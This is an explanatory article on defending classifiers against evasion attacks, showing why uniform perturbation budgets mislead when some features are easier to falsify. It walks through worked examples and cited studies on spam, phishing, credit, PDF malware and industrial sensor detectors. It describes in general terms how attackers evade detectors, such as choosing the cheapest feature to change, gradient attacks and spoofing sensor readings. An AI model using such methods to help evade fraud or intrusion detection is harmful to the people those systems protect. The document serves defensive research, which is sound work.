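# Training classifiers to withstand falsified test data when some features are easier to falsify than others

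## How a classifier's test inputs come to be falsified

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, using a rule that a training algorithm has fitted to past examples. Many classifiers affect whether people get something they want, such as a loan or access to potential customers' inboxes. Those people can gain by changing the input until the classifier gives the wrong answer. Researchers call this an *evasion attack*, and they call the study of such attacks and the defences against them *adversarial machine learning*.

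An input is usually a list of measurements, some of which are much easier to falsify than others. A fraudster can put a certificate on a new website in minutes. It is much harder for him to make a domain he registered yesterday look ten years old, although he can buy an old domain instead. A designer who knows about such differences can use them in training so that the classifier relies less on the measurements an adversary can easily change.

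### Features, scores and margins

A classifier's input is a *feature vector* x = (x_1, …, x_d), a list of d measurements x_j called *features*. A toy phishing filter might use three features: the age of the domain in years, whether the site has a valid certificate (1 or 0), and the number of urgent phrases such as "verify your account" on the page. A brand-new site with no certificate and two such phrases has x = (0, 0, 2).

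A *linear classifier* multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get the score w·x + b = w_1x_1 + … + w_dx_d + b. It flags the input as malicious when the score is zero or more. Suppose the weights are w = (−0.5, −2, 0.5) and b = 0.5. The new site scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the filter blocks it. If the owner adds a certificate, the score falls by 2 to −0.5 and the site passes. The owner would have to wait four years for the domain's age alone to lower the score by the same amount.

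The label y is +1 for a malicious input and −1 for a legitimate one. The *margin* is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right and grows as the input moves farther onto the correct side of the boundary between the classes. The phishing site has a margin of 1.5 before the owner adds the certificate and −0.5 after. Dividing the margin by the length of w gives the straight-line distance to the boundary, which before the change is 1.5/√4.5, or about 0.71.

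The *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − margin), turns the margin into a penalty. It is 0 at a margin of 1.5 and 1.5 at a margin of −0.5. At a margin of 0.4 it is 0.6, so a correct answer with a margin below 1 still receives a penalty. Training a support vector machine, a common linear classifier, means choosing w and b to keep the average hinge loss on the training examples low, usually with an extra penalty on large weights.

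### Why ordinary testing misses the problem

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by whether they target a classifier during or after training. In a *poisoning* attack, the adversary inserts or alters training examples so that the classifier learns the wrong weights. For example, the adversary might add a hundred phishing sites labelled "legitimate" to the training set. In an *evasion* attack, the adversary leaves the training data and the weights alone and falsifies an input to the finished classifier, as the owner of the toy site did with the certificate. The two can overlap if an operator keeps retraining on incoming data, but work on evasion generally assumes the training data is clean.

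A classifier's accuracy on inputs that nobody has falsified, or *clean accuracy*, gives little idea of how it will do against evasion. A designer normally holds back some of the collected examples, measures accuracy on them and expects about the same accuracy in use. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, first published in 2014, explain that this expectation requires the inputs in use to follow the same probability distribution as the collected data. Evasion violates this requirement by shifting the malicious inputs, though it leaves the legitimate ones unchanged. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, note that this shift differs from the ordinary drift of data over time because it depends on the classifier itself. For example, a spammer picks words to suit the filter he faces.

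### Describing the adversary

The claim that a classifier withstands falsification means little without a description of the adversary. Biggio, Fumera and Roli describe an adversary by her goal, her knowledge of the classifier and her capability to change the data, and later work has largely followed this scheme.

In an evasion attack, the adversary wants a malicious input accepted, but how far past the decision boundary she tries to push it can vary. She may have a fixed budget and push the score as far into the legitimate range as the budget allows. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) prefer this version in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, because an input that barely crosses the boundary fails as soon as the operator moves the threshold a little. Or she may look for the lowest-cost change that gets a correctly detected malicious input accepted.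 The total cost of that change is the *minimal evasion cost*.

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) shows that the cheapest attack on a linear classifier with continuous features changes only one feature. If moving feature j by one unit costs c_j, the adversary should change the feature with the largest ratio of weight to cost, |w_j|/c_j. For example, a feature with weight 2 that costs 10 per unit to move shifts the score by 0.2 points per unit of money, while a feature with weight 0.5 that costs 1 per unit shifts it by 0.5. The adversary should therefore change the second feature despite its smaller weight, provided that feature can move far enough.

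The adversary's knowledge ranges from *white-box*, where she knows everything including the weights, to *black-box*, where she can only send inputs and see the classifier's outputs. *Gray-box* covers the cases in between, such as an adversary who knows the features but not the weights. A defence that depends on hidden weights looks fragile. Lowd and Meek trained two linear spam filters on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages and simulated a spammer who knew neither set of weights but could send test messages to an account behind the filter and see which ones it blocked. Starting from one spam message and one legitimate one, and trying 1,000 common English words, he needed a median of about 25,000 test messages against one filter and 10,000 against the other. His disguised message then typically needed only about 11% more word changes than the best possible disguise. Across all the word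 lists they tried, however, the search failed at the outset in 16% of runs for one filter and 28% for the other, and an operator might well notice thousands of test messages.

Testing a classifier against a weak attack can also make it look more secure than it is. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files. Its makers reported in 2013 that their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files, and they attributed this to the detector's nonlinearity. According to Biggio and Roli, the attack was suited to linear classifiers, and the same researchers later used a better attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too.

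Some features are easier to falsify than others, and a description of the adversary's capability accounts for this by stating which features the adversary can change, how far, and which have to change together. Biggio and colleagues worked with PDF files and used counts of about 100 keywords as features. Adding an object to a PDF is easy, but removing one tends to corrupt the file, so they let the adversary raise the counts but not lower them. Even with this restriction, adding five to ten keywords nearly always got a malicious file past the linear detector when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files. The adversary raised whichever count lowered the detector's score fastest until that count reached its maximum, then moved on to the next.

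### Three limits on an attack

Without some limit the adversary could replace a phishing page by a page of recipes, which would pass any filter and be of no use to her. Write δ_j for the change to feature j, so that the falsified input is x + δ. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Carlini and Wagner, lists the three measures of change in wide use:

- **Largest change to any entry** (written L∞): max_j |δ_j| ≤ ε. The adversary may move every feature, each by at most ε.
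- **Total squared change** (L2): δ_1² + … + δ_d² ≤ ε². This bounds the straight-line distance between the original and the falsified input.
- **Number of entries changed** (L0): at most k of the δ_j differ from zero. Each of those k may move as far as its range of values permits.

The number ε or k is the adversary's *budget*. If the owner of the toy site adds a certificate and deletes one pressing phrase, then δ = (0, 1, −1), the largest change is 1, the Euclidean distance is √2 and the number of changed entries is 2.

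These limits allow quite different attacks. Under the largest-change limit with ε = 0.4, the adversary's best move against the toy filter is to shift all three features by 0.4 in whichever direction lowers the score. This lowers it by 0.4 × (0.5 + 2 + 0.5) = 1.2, which leaves a margin of 0.3, so the filter still blocks the site. Under the total-squared limit with the same ε, the drop is 0.4 × √4.5, about 0.85. An adversary who may change one entry completely adds the certificate and gets past the filter. The first two calculations also let the adversary add four-tenths of a certificate, which is impossible because a site either has a certificate or doesn't. All three limits are *uniform budgets*, meaning that they apply in the same way to every feature.

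For images, researchers choose such limits to approximate what a person would fail to notice, though Carlini and Wagner concede that none measures this perfectly. For security work, by contrast, Biggio and colleagues write that the distance should reflect the effort or cost of the manipulation, and that the right choice depends on the application.

### Robust training as a min-max problem

Once a designer has fixed the set S of permitted changes, training for robustness has a compact statement. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

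min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for everything that training can adjust (w and b in a linear classifier), L is a loss such as the hinge loss, and E is the average over examples x with their labels y. In the inner maximum, the adversary finds the permitted change that most increases the loss for a given example and classifier. In the outer minimum, the designer chooses the classifier that makes this worst-case loss smallest on average over the examples. In the toy case with a largest change of 0.4, the site has a hinge loss of 0 before any change and 0.7 after the worst permitted change. Robust training uses the 0.7 where ordinary training uses the 0, so it may change the weights to reduce that loss.

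The idea is older than machine learning, and Mądry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald. It is appealing because it covers a whole class of attacks at once. If the loss on an example stays low enough for every δ in S, no permitted change to that example will fool the classifier, even one that nobody has thought of yet. The guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S, however, so a badly chosen S protects against the wrong adversary. *Robust accuracy*, the accuracy when an adversary may falsify each input within the budget, likewise depends on S.

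For a linear classifier and the limits above, designers can compute the inner maximum exactly, as in the toy calculations. For a neural network, they generally have to search for it, and the search may miss the worst case. The practical method is *adversarial training*, in which designers make the most harmful change they can find to each training example, then train the classifier on the changed examples.

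### Spam, loans and sensor readings

In a 2004 study, Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer incurs a separate penalty for changing each feature and earns a reward for each spam message that gets through. In the simplest version, each added word carried a penalty of 1 and each success earned 20, so the spammer had reason to add up to about 20 words. The test collection held 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. A standard filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that took the attack into account by estimating how likely each incoming message was to be some other spam message, disguised at the lowest total penalty. That filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail.

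The recovery is large, but the setting favoured the defender. The new filter used exact values for how hard each change was for the spammer, and the spammer did not know that the filter had changed. The recovery was also less complete when the spammer replaced words with synonyms. In that case the standard filter missed 408 messages and the new one missed 164.

Real attackers often use cruder methods than the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found that attackers had disguised 100 of them by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of optimisation methods.

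Some features in a credit application are easier to falsify than others. Suppose a lender's classifier uses the applicant's stated income, time at the current address, and repayment record from a credit bureau. The applicant enters the first two himself and can easily inflate either, though inflating income would be harder if the lender asked for payslips. The repayment record comes from the bureau, so unless there is fraud there, he can improve it only by repaying debts. The improved record is then accurate, and the lender should want to take it into account.

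In an industrial plant, which readings an intruder can falsify depends on which instruments he can reach. Controllers send sensor readings to a central server, often over protocols without authentication or encryption, and software there checks the readings for anomalies. By spoofing some of them, an intruder can hide the harm he is doing to the process. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, tried such spoofing on four published anomaly detectors and evaded three. In at least one test, replacing readings with a constant value reduced the share of detected anomalies to zero.

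The intruder's work is harder because the readings depend on one another. If he replays an old water-level reading from a tank while a flow meter he cannot tamper with shows water coming in, the two readings conflict, and a detector that compares them can raise an alarm. For this intruder, the flow reading is an *immutable feature*, one that he cannot change at all.

### From spam filters to images

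The field's first problems came from spam. Dalvi and colleagues assumed in their 2004 game that each side knew the other's parameters, and a year later Lowd and Meek showed how a spammer could do without that knowledge. Both papers dealt with linear filters, and for some years many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would hold up better. The attack that Biggio and colleagues published in 2013 dispelled much of that hope. It computes the gradient of the score (the direction in which the score rises fastest), moves the input a small step in the opposite direction, brings it back within the limit on total change if it has gone past it, and repeats. This works on any classifier with a smooth enough score, although against neural networks the attack also had to steer the input towards known legitimate examples. At about the same time, Christian Szegedy and colleagues were studying what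 deep image-recognition networks had learned, and found that changes too slight for a person to see could make the networks give wrong answers. Interest grew so fast after 2014 that some papers dated the whole field from that year, an error that Biggio and Roli corrected. The new work was mostly about images, where one pixel is about as easy to change as another, so it is sensible to limit the change to every pixel by the same ε. Researchers largely lost sight of differences in how hard features are to change, which the 2004 game had included.

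## Why it misleads to treat all features as equally easy to falsify

Under the largest-change limit, a uniform budget of ε assumes that the adversary can move every feature by as much as ε and none by more. The *susceptibility* s_j of feature j is how far the adversary can move it per unit of budget. A uniform budget gives every s_j the same value, so a phishing filter has to treat the wording of a page as being as easy to falsify as the age of its domain.

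The claim also depends on the units. A change of 1 means a year for one feature and a phrase for another, so researchers usually *standardise* the features first. They subtract each feature's mean, divide by its standard deviation and state ε in standard deviations. This removes the units but assumes that the adversary can move a feature further if its values vary more among ordinary inputs. Suppose the domain ages in the training data have a standard deviation of six years. A budget of 0.3 then allows the fraudster to add nearly two years of domain age. The certificate feature is either 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is at most about 0.5, and the same budget allows a change of at most about 0.15. That is too small to add a certificate, even though a certificate is much easier to get than two extra years of domain age.

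### Pixels and table columns

Treating all features equally was reasonable for images, where researchers were mostly interested in changes that nobody would see. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) point out in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* that every entry of an image vector also represents a pixel's colour, so the entries share a scale.

Neither condition holds for most tabular data. Kireev and colleagues give the example of a fraud detector that uses the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. It is unclear whether a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone counts as "imperceptible", and the fraudster has no particular reason to care. He would raise the amount from $200 to $2,000 if the payment still went through. He is constrained by the cost of each change.

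Table columns also depend on one another. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.62 between loan size and repayment period in a German credit dataset. An attack that shifts every column equally would break such relationships.

Attacks designed for images can even produce inputs that could not exist. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked a network-intrusion detector that used four features. Two were categories, each coded as a set of entries in which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0. An image-style attack changed 81.8% of the detector's answers, but it raised some category entries as high as 247,739. When Silva and colleagues forced the results back to valid values, the attack changed 42.9% of the answers. Another attack, which kept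 inputs within the table's rules from the start, changed 89.2%.

An unsuitable attack can therefore make a detector look either too weak or too strong. Silva and colleagues combine their measurements into a robustness score out of 100 that mostly discounts impossible inputs. In the worst case, the detector scored 73 against the original image-style attacks and 13 against the attacks adapted to tabular data.

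### How a uniform budget can favour the worst classifier

Take a malicious input x = (2, 1) and three linear classifiers with b = 0 that flag an input when its score is zero or more. The adversary has one unit of budget, so she can move each feature j by s_j in either direction. Her best attack lowers the score by s_1|w_1| + s_2|w_2|.

| Classifier | Weights | Score before attack | Worst score if s = (1.1, 1.1) | Worst score if s = (2, 0.2) |
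|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | (1.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| C | (0.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

A designer who assumes s = (1.1, 1.1) will prefer B. The weights of each classifier add up to 2, so the assumed attack lowers all three scores by 2.2 points and leaves their order unchanged. Suppose the adversary can actually move feature 1 by 2 and feature 2 by only 0.2. B then loses 2 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 3.1 points, while C loses only 1.3, making B the worst of the three and C the best. The susceptibilities add up to 2.2 in both cases, so the reversal comes entirely from how they are divided between the features.

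Robust training with the uniform budget would make the same mistake on this input. The hinge losses after the assumed attack are 0.2 for A, 0 for B and 0.7 for C, so training would favour B. After the real attack, the losses are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.

Changing ε does not help, because B scores one point higher than C at every value. If the designer raises ε to 2 to cover feature 1 fully, the scores fall to −1, −0.5 and −1.5 for A, B and C, and he would conclude that none of them can withstand the attack. Yet C withstands the real attack by a margin of 1.2 points. If he lowers ε to 0.2 to suit feature 2, all three look safe and B scores highest, at 3.1.

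### What the errors cost

Erdemir and colleagues illustrate the same dilemma with a diagram of points in two dimensions. Training with a circle of radius 0.5 around each point separates the classes but leaves part of the vertical direction unprotected. A radius of 0.8 covers the vertical direction, but the circles overlap horizontally and the classifier gets some unaltered points wrong. An ellipse that reaches 0.5 horizontally and 0.8 vertically avoids both problems.

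Protecting features that nobody can falsify can waste accuracy. To withstand changes in a feature, a classifier generally has to rely on it less, which lowers accuracy if the feature is informative. Kireev and colleagues measured an extreme case by blanking out every feature that their adversary could change. Accuracy barely changed on a dataset of Twitter bots (77.5% to 77.3%), but it fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on card transactions and from 68.0% to 55.6% on home loans, where random guessing gets about 50%. A designer might accept such a loss to stop a real attack, but protecting a feature that the applicant cannot falsify, such as a credit bureau's repayment record, would sacrifice accuracy without preventing any attack.

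Treating all features as equally easy to falsify can also make a defence abstain more often. Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of an input with random noise added and returns the most common answer, but abstains if that answer lacks a reliable majority. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, applied it to detectors built on language models. The defence abstained on up to 68% of inputs with noise on every feature, but on 8% with noise only on the features that an attacker can set directly.

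This comparison favors the selective version, because Li had trained the detector with noise only on the controllable features. When Li trained another detector with noise on every feature, the selective version's lead in certified accuracy (the share of inputs with a correct answer and a guarantee) was 4 to 19 percentage points on one dataset. Adding noise to the same number of randomly chosen features did almost as well, within 2 points on average, so much of the gain seems to come from disturbing fewer features. Still, a guarantee about randomly chosen features is of little use if the attacker can change others.

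Under-protection is harder to notice because a test with the same uniform budget will not reveal it. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) looked for it using real files. They retrained four detectors of malicious PDFs on simulated attacks that changed the features directly and were penalized for the overall size of the change. They then attacked the detectors with EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in actual PDFs and checks that the malicious function survives.

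Retraining worked for the two detectors that use a file's content, but it did not adequately protect the two that use its internal structure. Tong and colleagues then identified *conserved* features, which an adversary cannot change in isolation without breaking the malicious function. When they held these fixed in the simulation, retraining worked for the structure-based detectors too. The original simulation had probably led those detectors to rely too little on features that a real adversary has to leave alone, much as the uniform budget favours B in the example. The result for the content-based detectors shows that the error can also be harmless.

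Erdemir and colleagues found a moderate difference between uniform and uneven budgets on PDFs. They trained neural networks with budgets of about the same average size, then tested them on files made with EvadeML. The undefended network caught 11.1% of these files, the uniformly trained one 87.4% and the unevenly trained one 92.9%, so the uniform budget provided most of the benefit. The two defences had nearly the same accuracy on unaltered files, at 97.64% and 97.83%. The gap in detection was often larger on a Twitter spam dataset. Against one standard attack, the uniform defence caught 53.2% of falsified inputs and the uneven one 88.8%, again at equal average size. However, the uneven budgets in both tests were based on the spread and correlations of the legitimate data, not on how easily someone could falsify each feature. The results show that the shape of the budget matters, but not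 how much a designer would gain by rating that ease accurately.

### Current practice

Many researchers use equal budgets even though they know about the problem. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, July 2026) cites a 2022 criticism by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues that much work on network security borrows its picture of the attacker from computer vision, although a real attacker has to produce valid traffic that follows the network's protocols. Rajhans and Khawarey still let their own adversary move each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations, which they list as a limitation.

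They argue that the assumption that all features are equally easy to falsify suits phishing better than network traffic. A phisher builds the page and chooses its address, so he controls most features of both. In network traffic, the number of packets limits the number of bytes, so changing one without the other can produce a record of traffic that no network could carry. This seems right, but controlling two features does not make them equally easy to change. The assumption would suit a phishing filter less well if the filter also used the age of the domain, which is harder to falsify.

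Nassiri, Challa and colleagues made the same choice in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (November 2026). Tabular foundation models are pretrained at large scale and classify new rows using labelled examples supplied at the time of use. Nassiri and colleagues tested two of them, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, along with a conventional classifier, on two network-traffic datasets with 75 and 114 features. The adversary could change every feature by up to the same number of standard deviations. On one dataset, with a limit of 0.3 standard deviations, the attack changed TabPFN-2.5's answer 54 percentage points more often than random noise of the same size did. Nassiri and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they treated every retained feature as attacker-controllable. They present the result as a weakness of the model and do not claim that an attacker could generate the traffic.

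Some recent work holds the immutable features fixed but treats all the others alike. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) separates fields that an applicant can often manipulate, such as self-reported income, from fields that he cannot, such as date of birth, but applies a single budget of 0.05 to all the changeable fields. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), which uses a corrected version of one of Nassiri and colleagues' datasets, lets the attacker change 42 features that depend on what his own machine sends and when, and holds the victim's replies fixed.

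Each of those 42 features again gets the same budget, but the real changes this permits differ from feature to feature. At ε = 0.2, the attacker can multiply a typical feature by about 1.9 (interquartile range 1.4 to 2.8). The halfway approach is a clear improvement where some features are immutable. It would not help in the A/B/C example, because the adversary can move both features a little and the designer would still choose B.

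### The case for uniform budgets

The most practical argument for a uniform budget is that nobody has to rate the features. It also allows designers to use generic attacks, which are quick to run. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) found that attacks that produce realistic inputs were 3.8 to 22,650 times slower than generic ones. Training on the generic attacks protected effectively against the realistic ones in botnet detection, but helped little or not at all in text classification and malware detection. It helped when the generic attacks moved inputs in similar directions to the realistic attacks and about as far, which is hard to check without a realistic attack for comparison.

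A uniform budget also requires judgement. Someone has to choose ε and the scaling, and as Kireev and colleagues note, the acceptable size of a change comes from knowledge of the domain. They add that a defender with a cost-based budget needs only a lower bound on the adversary's costs, since a system that withstands an adversary with those costs also withstands one with higher costs. Rough ratings may therefore be good enough, provided that any errors overstate how easy a feature is to falsify.

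Uniform budgets also make it easier to compare studies. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) defends attacking normalised features as a standard protocol that measures the model's robustness separately from domain constraints. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk models, similarly describes its uniform budget of 0.1 as a "first-order robustness stress test" and calls for future work to use budgets based on money and attacker costs.

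This argument is sound for classifiers tested on the same data with the same scaling and ε. It is much weaker across datasets, because changing a feature by a tenth of a standard deviation may be trivial in one dataset and impossible in another. Even on a single dataset, the model that best withstands equal changes need not be the one that best withstands the real adversary, as the example shows. Researchers could report results under a uniform limit for comparison and base any claim about security on tests that allow larger changes to features that are easier to falsify.

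The remaining argument is that a defender who knows nothing about the adversary has no reason to treat features differently. Suppose the designer in the example knows that the adversary can move one feature by 2 and the other by 0.2, but not which is which. If feature 1 is easier to move, the worst scores are 0.8 for A, 0.4 for B and 1.2 for C. If feature 2 is easier, they are 0.8, 2.2 and −0.6. A cautious designer would choose A, whose score never falls below 0.8, and would be right to avoid C, which fails if feature 2 is easier to move.

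This supports an older rule of thumb for linear classifiers, described in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020), that evenly spread weights should force the adversary to change more features. It gives less support to the uniform budget, which would have led the designer to B. Not knowing which feature is easier to falsify is different from knowing that they are equally easy. Most designers also know something about which features are easier to falsify, for example that a loan applicant can inflate his stated income more easily than he can alter a credit bureau's records.

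Tong and colleagues provide some evidence for preparing broadly when the attack is unknown. Detectors retrained on EvadeML's files were fragile against other attacks on real PDFs, while detectors retrained on simulated changes to the features resisted all of them well. But they kept the conserved features fixed in that simulation, so the result supports a broad budget that makes exceptions for features known to be hard to change.

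## Rating how easily each feature can be falsified

To replace a uniform budget with an uneven one, designers give each feature j a susceptibility s_j, so that an adversary with budget ε can move the feature by at most ε·s_j. They get these ratings in many ways, from asking fraud investigators what a forged payslip costs to computing correlations in the training data, but several popular methods measure something other than how easily a feature can be falsified.

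### Four properties that are easy to confuse

| Property | Question | Example from a loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility | Can the adversary change it? | Years at the current address, if nobody checks what the applicant writes |
| Importance | Does the classifier rely on it? | Late payments recorded by a credit bureau |
| Noise sensitivity | Does a small random change alter the output? | Debt as a share of income, if a decision tree splits at 40% and the applicant is at 39.9% |
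| Natural variability | How much does it differ among honest inputs? | Age, which may run from 18 to over 80 |

A feature can be high on one of these and low on another. The classifier may rely heavily on the bureau's record, but the applicant cannot edit it. Applicants' ages differ widely, but the lender reads them from passports.

All four have simple formulas for a linear classifier. Let w_j be the weight of feature j and σ_j its standard deviation among honest inputs, which measures its natural variability. A common measure of importance is |w_j|σ_j, roughly how much the feature moves the score from one honest input to the next. The noise sensitivity is about |w_j|τ, the amount a random error of typical size τ in the feature moves the score. An adversary with one unit of budget can move the score by |w_j|s_j.

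Suppose age and years at the address both have a weight of 0.05 per year, with standard deviations of 12 and 5 years. With one unit of budget, the adversary can add 10 years at the address but can't change age. Age is the more important feature when measured by weight times standard deviation (0.6 against 0.25), but the adversary can gain points only from the address, where the 10 extra years add 0.5.

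Only s_j describes the adversary. Robust training already accounts for the weights, because its inner maximum is taken at the most harmful permitted change. A designer who also includes a feature's importance in s_j counts that importance twice.

### Costs in money and time

The most direct method is to estimate what each change would cost the adversary. If moving feature j by one unit costs c_j, and the cost is proportional to the size of the change, then s_j = 1/c_j. Kireev and colleagues prefer costs to distances partly because costs can be assigned to changes in categorical features as well as numerical ones. The costs of several changes can also be added up.

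This method needs people who know how attackers work. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) suggest that these experts consider the money an attacker would spend to change the feature, any loss of malicious function, and the suspicion the change would attract. The rating can also depend on the direction of the change and on whether the attack starts from a malicious or a harmless input.

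Chen and colleagues rated the cost to a spammer of increasing and of decreasing each of 25 features in a detector for spam links on Twitter. The ratings were negligible, low, medium or high. One feature is the average number of domains on each server that hosts the spammer's landing pages. To lower it, the spammer would have to rent more servers from hosting companies that tolerate malicious content, so they rated the cost of a decrease as high and the cost of an increase as negligible.

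Turning such ratings into numbers is harder. Chen and colleagues gave each category a permitted change, as a share of the feature's largest value. One version used 8% for negligible cost, 4% for low, 2% for medium and 0 for high. They tried 19 versions and recommend tuning these shares to balance accuracy and robustness. That is reasonable as engineering, but it means that only the ranking of the categories comes from knowledge of spammers, and the shares are no longer estimates of what an adversary can do.

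Another weakness is that the cost of changing some features is unknown. In their data on card transactions, Kireev and colleagues let the adversary change only three features: the type of card, the email domain and the type of device. They chose these because they could describe how to change each one and estimate what that would cost. This is sensible for an experiment, but a designer who does the same in practice will treat a feature as impossible to change when the cost of changing it is only unknown.

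### Lists of immutable features and records of past attacks

A list of immutable features requires only a yes or no for each feature, which experts can usually give more reliably than a price for falsifying it. The designer sets s_j = 0 for every feature on the list. Such a list treats all the remaining features alike, and it often depends on somebody checking the data. For example, an applicant's date of birth is immutable only if the lender looks at his passport.

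elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, replace the list with a score from 0 to 1. They designed it for intrusion detectors that summarise each network connection as a row of features. The score is the fifth root of the product of five numbers:

- 0 if the feature identifies a protocol, address or service that the attack needs, and 1 otherwise.
- A number from 0.5 for a yes/no feature up to 1 for a feature with 255 or more possible values.
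- 0.5 + 0.5/2^k, where k is the number of other features that correlate strongly with it.
- 0 if it describes the victim's replies or other connections and the attacker has no way to influence it, 0.5 if she can do so only through several of her own features, and 1 otherwise.
- 0.5 if changing it means altering the whole connection, as with an average, and 1 otherwise.

If the longest gap between the attacker's packets can take thousands of values and correlates with two other features, its third number is 0.625 and the rest are 1, so its score is 0.625^(1/5), or about 0.91. The average gap, with the same correlations, scores 0.79. elShehaby and Matrawy call a feature highly changeable if it scores 0.87 or more.

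This score mainly separates features the attacker can't change, which score zero, from those the attacker can. It distinguishes little among the changeable features, because each scores at least 0.57 even if it has every disadvantage on the list. If the score were used directly as s_j, the hardest of these features to falsify would be allowed more than half as much change as the easiest.

To check the score, elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed eight published papers on attacks that alter real traffic and worked out which features each attack would affect. Most of those features had high scores. This is encouraging, but the same two people assigned the scores and interpreted the attacks.

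Designers can also base the ratings on past attacks. Erdemir and colleagues knew that certain attacks on Windows malware detectors add bytes to a file without changing its core function, which affects only three groups of features. They allowed only those groups to change during training, then tested the detector on the same attacks. They rightly call this the best case for expert knowledge, since a defender seldom knows the next attack so exactly.

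Attack records are also biased because they show what attackers did to get past an older classifier. If the old phishing filter ignored domain age, phishers had no reason to buy old domains, so the records will contain few examples. A feature that was often falsified in the records is certainly changeable, but the absence of a feature from the records is much weaker evidence that it is hard to change.

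### Testing which features a malicious file needs

A designer can find fixed features in malicious files by experiment. Tong and colleagues found their conserved features, the ones that the malicious function depends on, this way. Their main example is SL2013, a PDF malware detector with 6,087 yes/no features. Each feature records whether a file contains a particular *structural path*, a chain of references from the file's root to one of its objects. For example, the path /OpenAction/JS leads to a script that runs when somebody opens the file.

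Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Delete one object from a malicious PDF, rebuild the file and run it in a sandbox, an isolated system that watches for malicious behaviour. If that behaviour disappears, put the object's path on a list of candidates. Repeat for every object.
2. For each candidate, replace the object with one from a harmless PDF and run the file again. If the file is still malicious, strike the path off the list.
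3. Do the same for other malicious PDFs and pool the lists. Drop a path if the files that did not need it outnumber the files that did by at least three to one.

Deleting an object also removes any path that runs through it, so the algorithm records these dependencies and drops dependent paths together.

With 40 files, a path that 11 files need and 29 do not would stay on the pooled list, because 29 is less than 3 × 11. Tong and colleagues chose this threshold because they preferred to keep features that matter to the malicious function. As a result, the list can include a path that an adversary could remove from most of her files. Treating a changeable feature as fixed is usually more dangerous for a defender than the reverse.

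The algorithm found 8 conserved features for SL2013, 7 among the 961 features of Hidost, a later version of SL2013, and 4 among the 135 features of PDFRate-B, a detector that uses yes/no features of a file's content and metadata. About half of the conserved features concern JavaScript, and others are more ordinary, such as /Pages.

Ordinary statistical methods are bad at finding conserved features. Tong and colleagues trained a linear classifier on SL2013's features with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and raised the penalty until eight features were left, only three of which were conserved. To include all the conserved features, they had to lower the penalty until the classifier used 510 features.

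This happens because statistical selection picks features that differ between malicious and harmless files. A conserved feature may be common in both, as /Pages probably is. A feature that separates the classes well may only reflect attackers' laziness. For example, malicious PDFs often have no author listed, but an attacker can easily add one.

Tong and colleagues then used the conserved features in adversarial training. Their simulated adversary starts from a malicious feature vector x_M and looks for the x that minimises

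f(x) + λ·Σ_i (x_i − x_M,i)²

where f(x) is the detector's score and λ sets the penalty for changing features. To this they added the requirement that x_i = x_M,i for every conserved feature i. They added the resulting examples to the training data, retrained the detector and repeated the process. The table gives the share of 100 malicious test files that EvadeML, the tool that edits real PDFs, failed to disguise.

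| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16% | 2% |
| Simulated attack, all features free | 62% | 70% |
| Simulated attack, conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% |
| EvadeML's own files | 96% | 98% |

Holding a handful of features fixed, out of thousands, thus brought most of the benefit of training on EvadeML itself, which is much slower to run. PDFRate-B withstood EvadeML even before retraining, so it had no robustness to gain. Holding its conserved features fixed instead prevented most of the accuracy loss that retraining otherwise caused on unaltered files.

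The results depend on which features are on the list, and a change that helps one classifier can hurt another. Tong and colleagues also tried fixing only the conserved features that involve JavaScript, which they thought an expert would pick. With this shorter list, SL2013 reached 100%, better than with the full list, but Hidost reached only 53%, worse than with nothing fixed. They acknowledge that the effect of small changes to the list is an open question.

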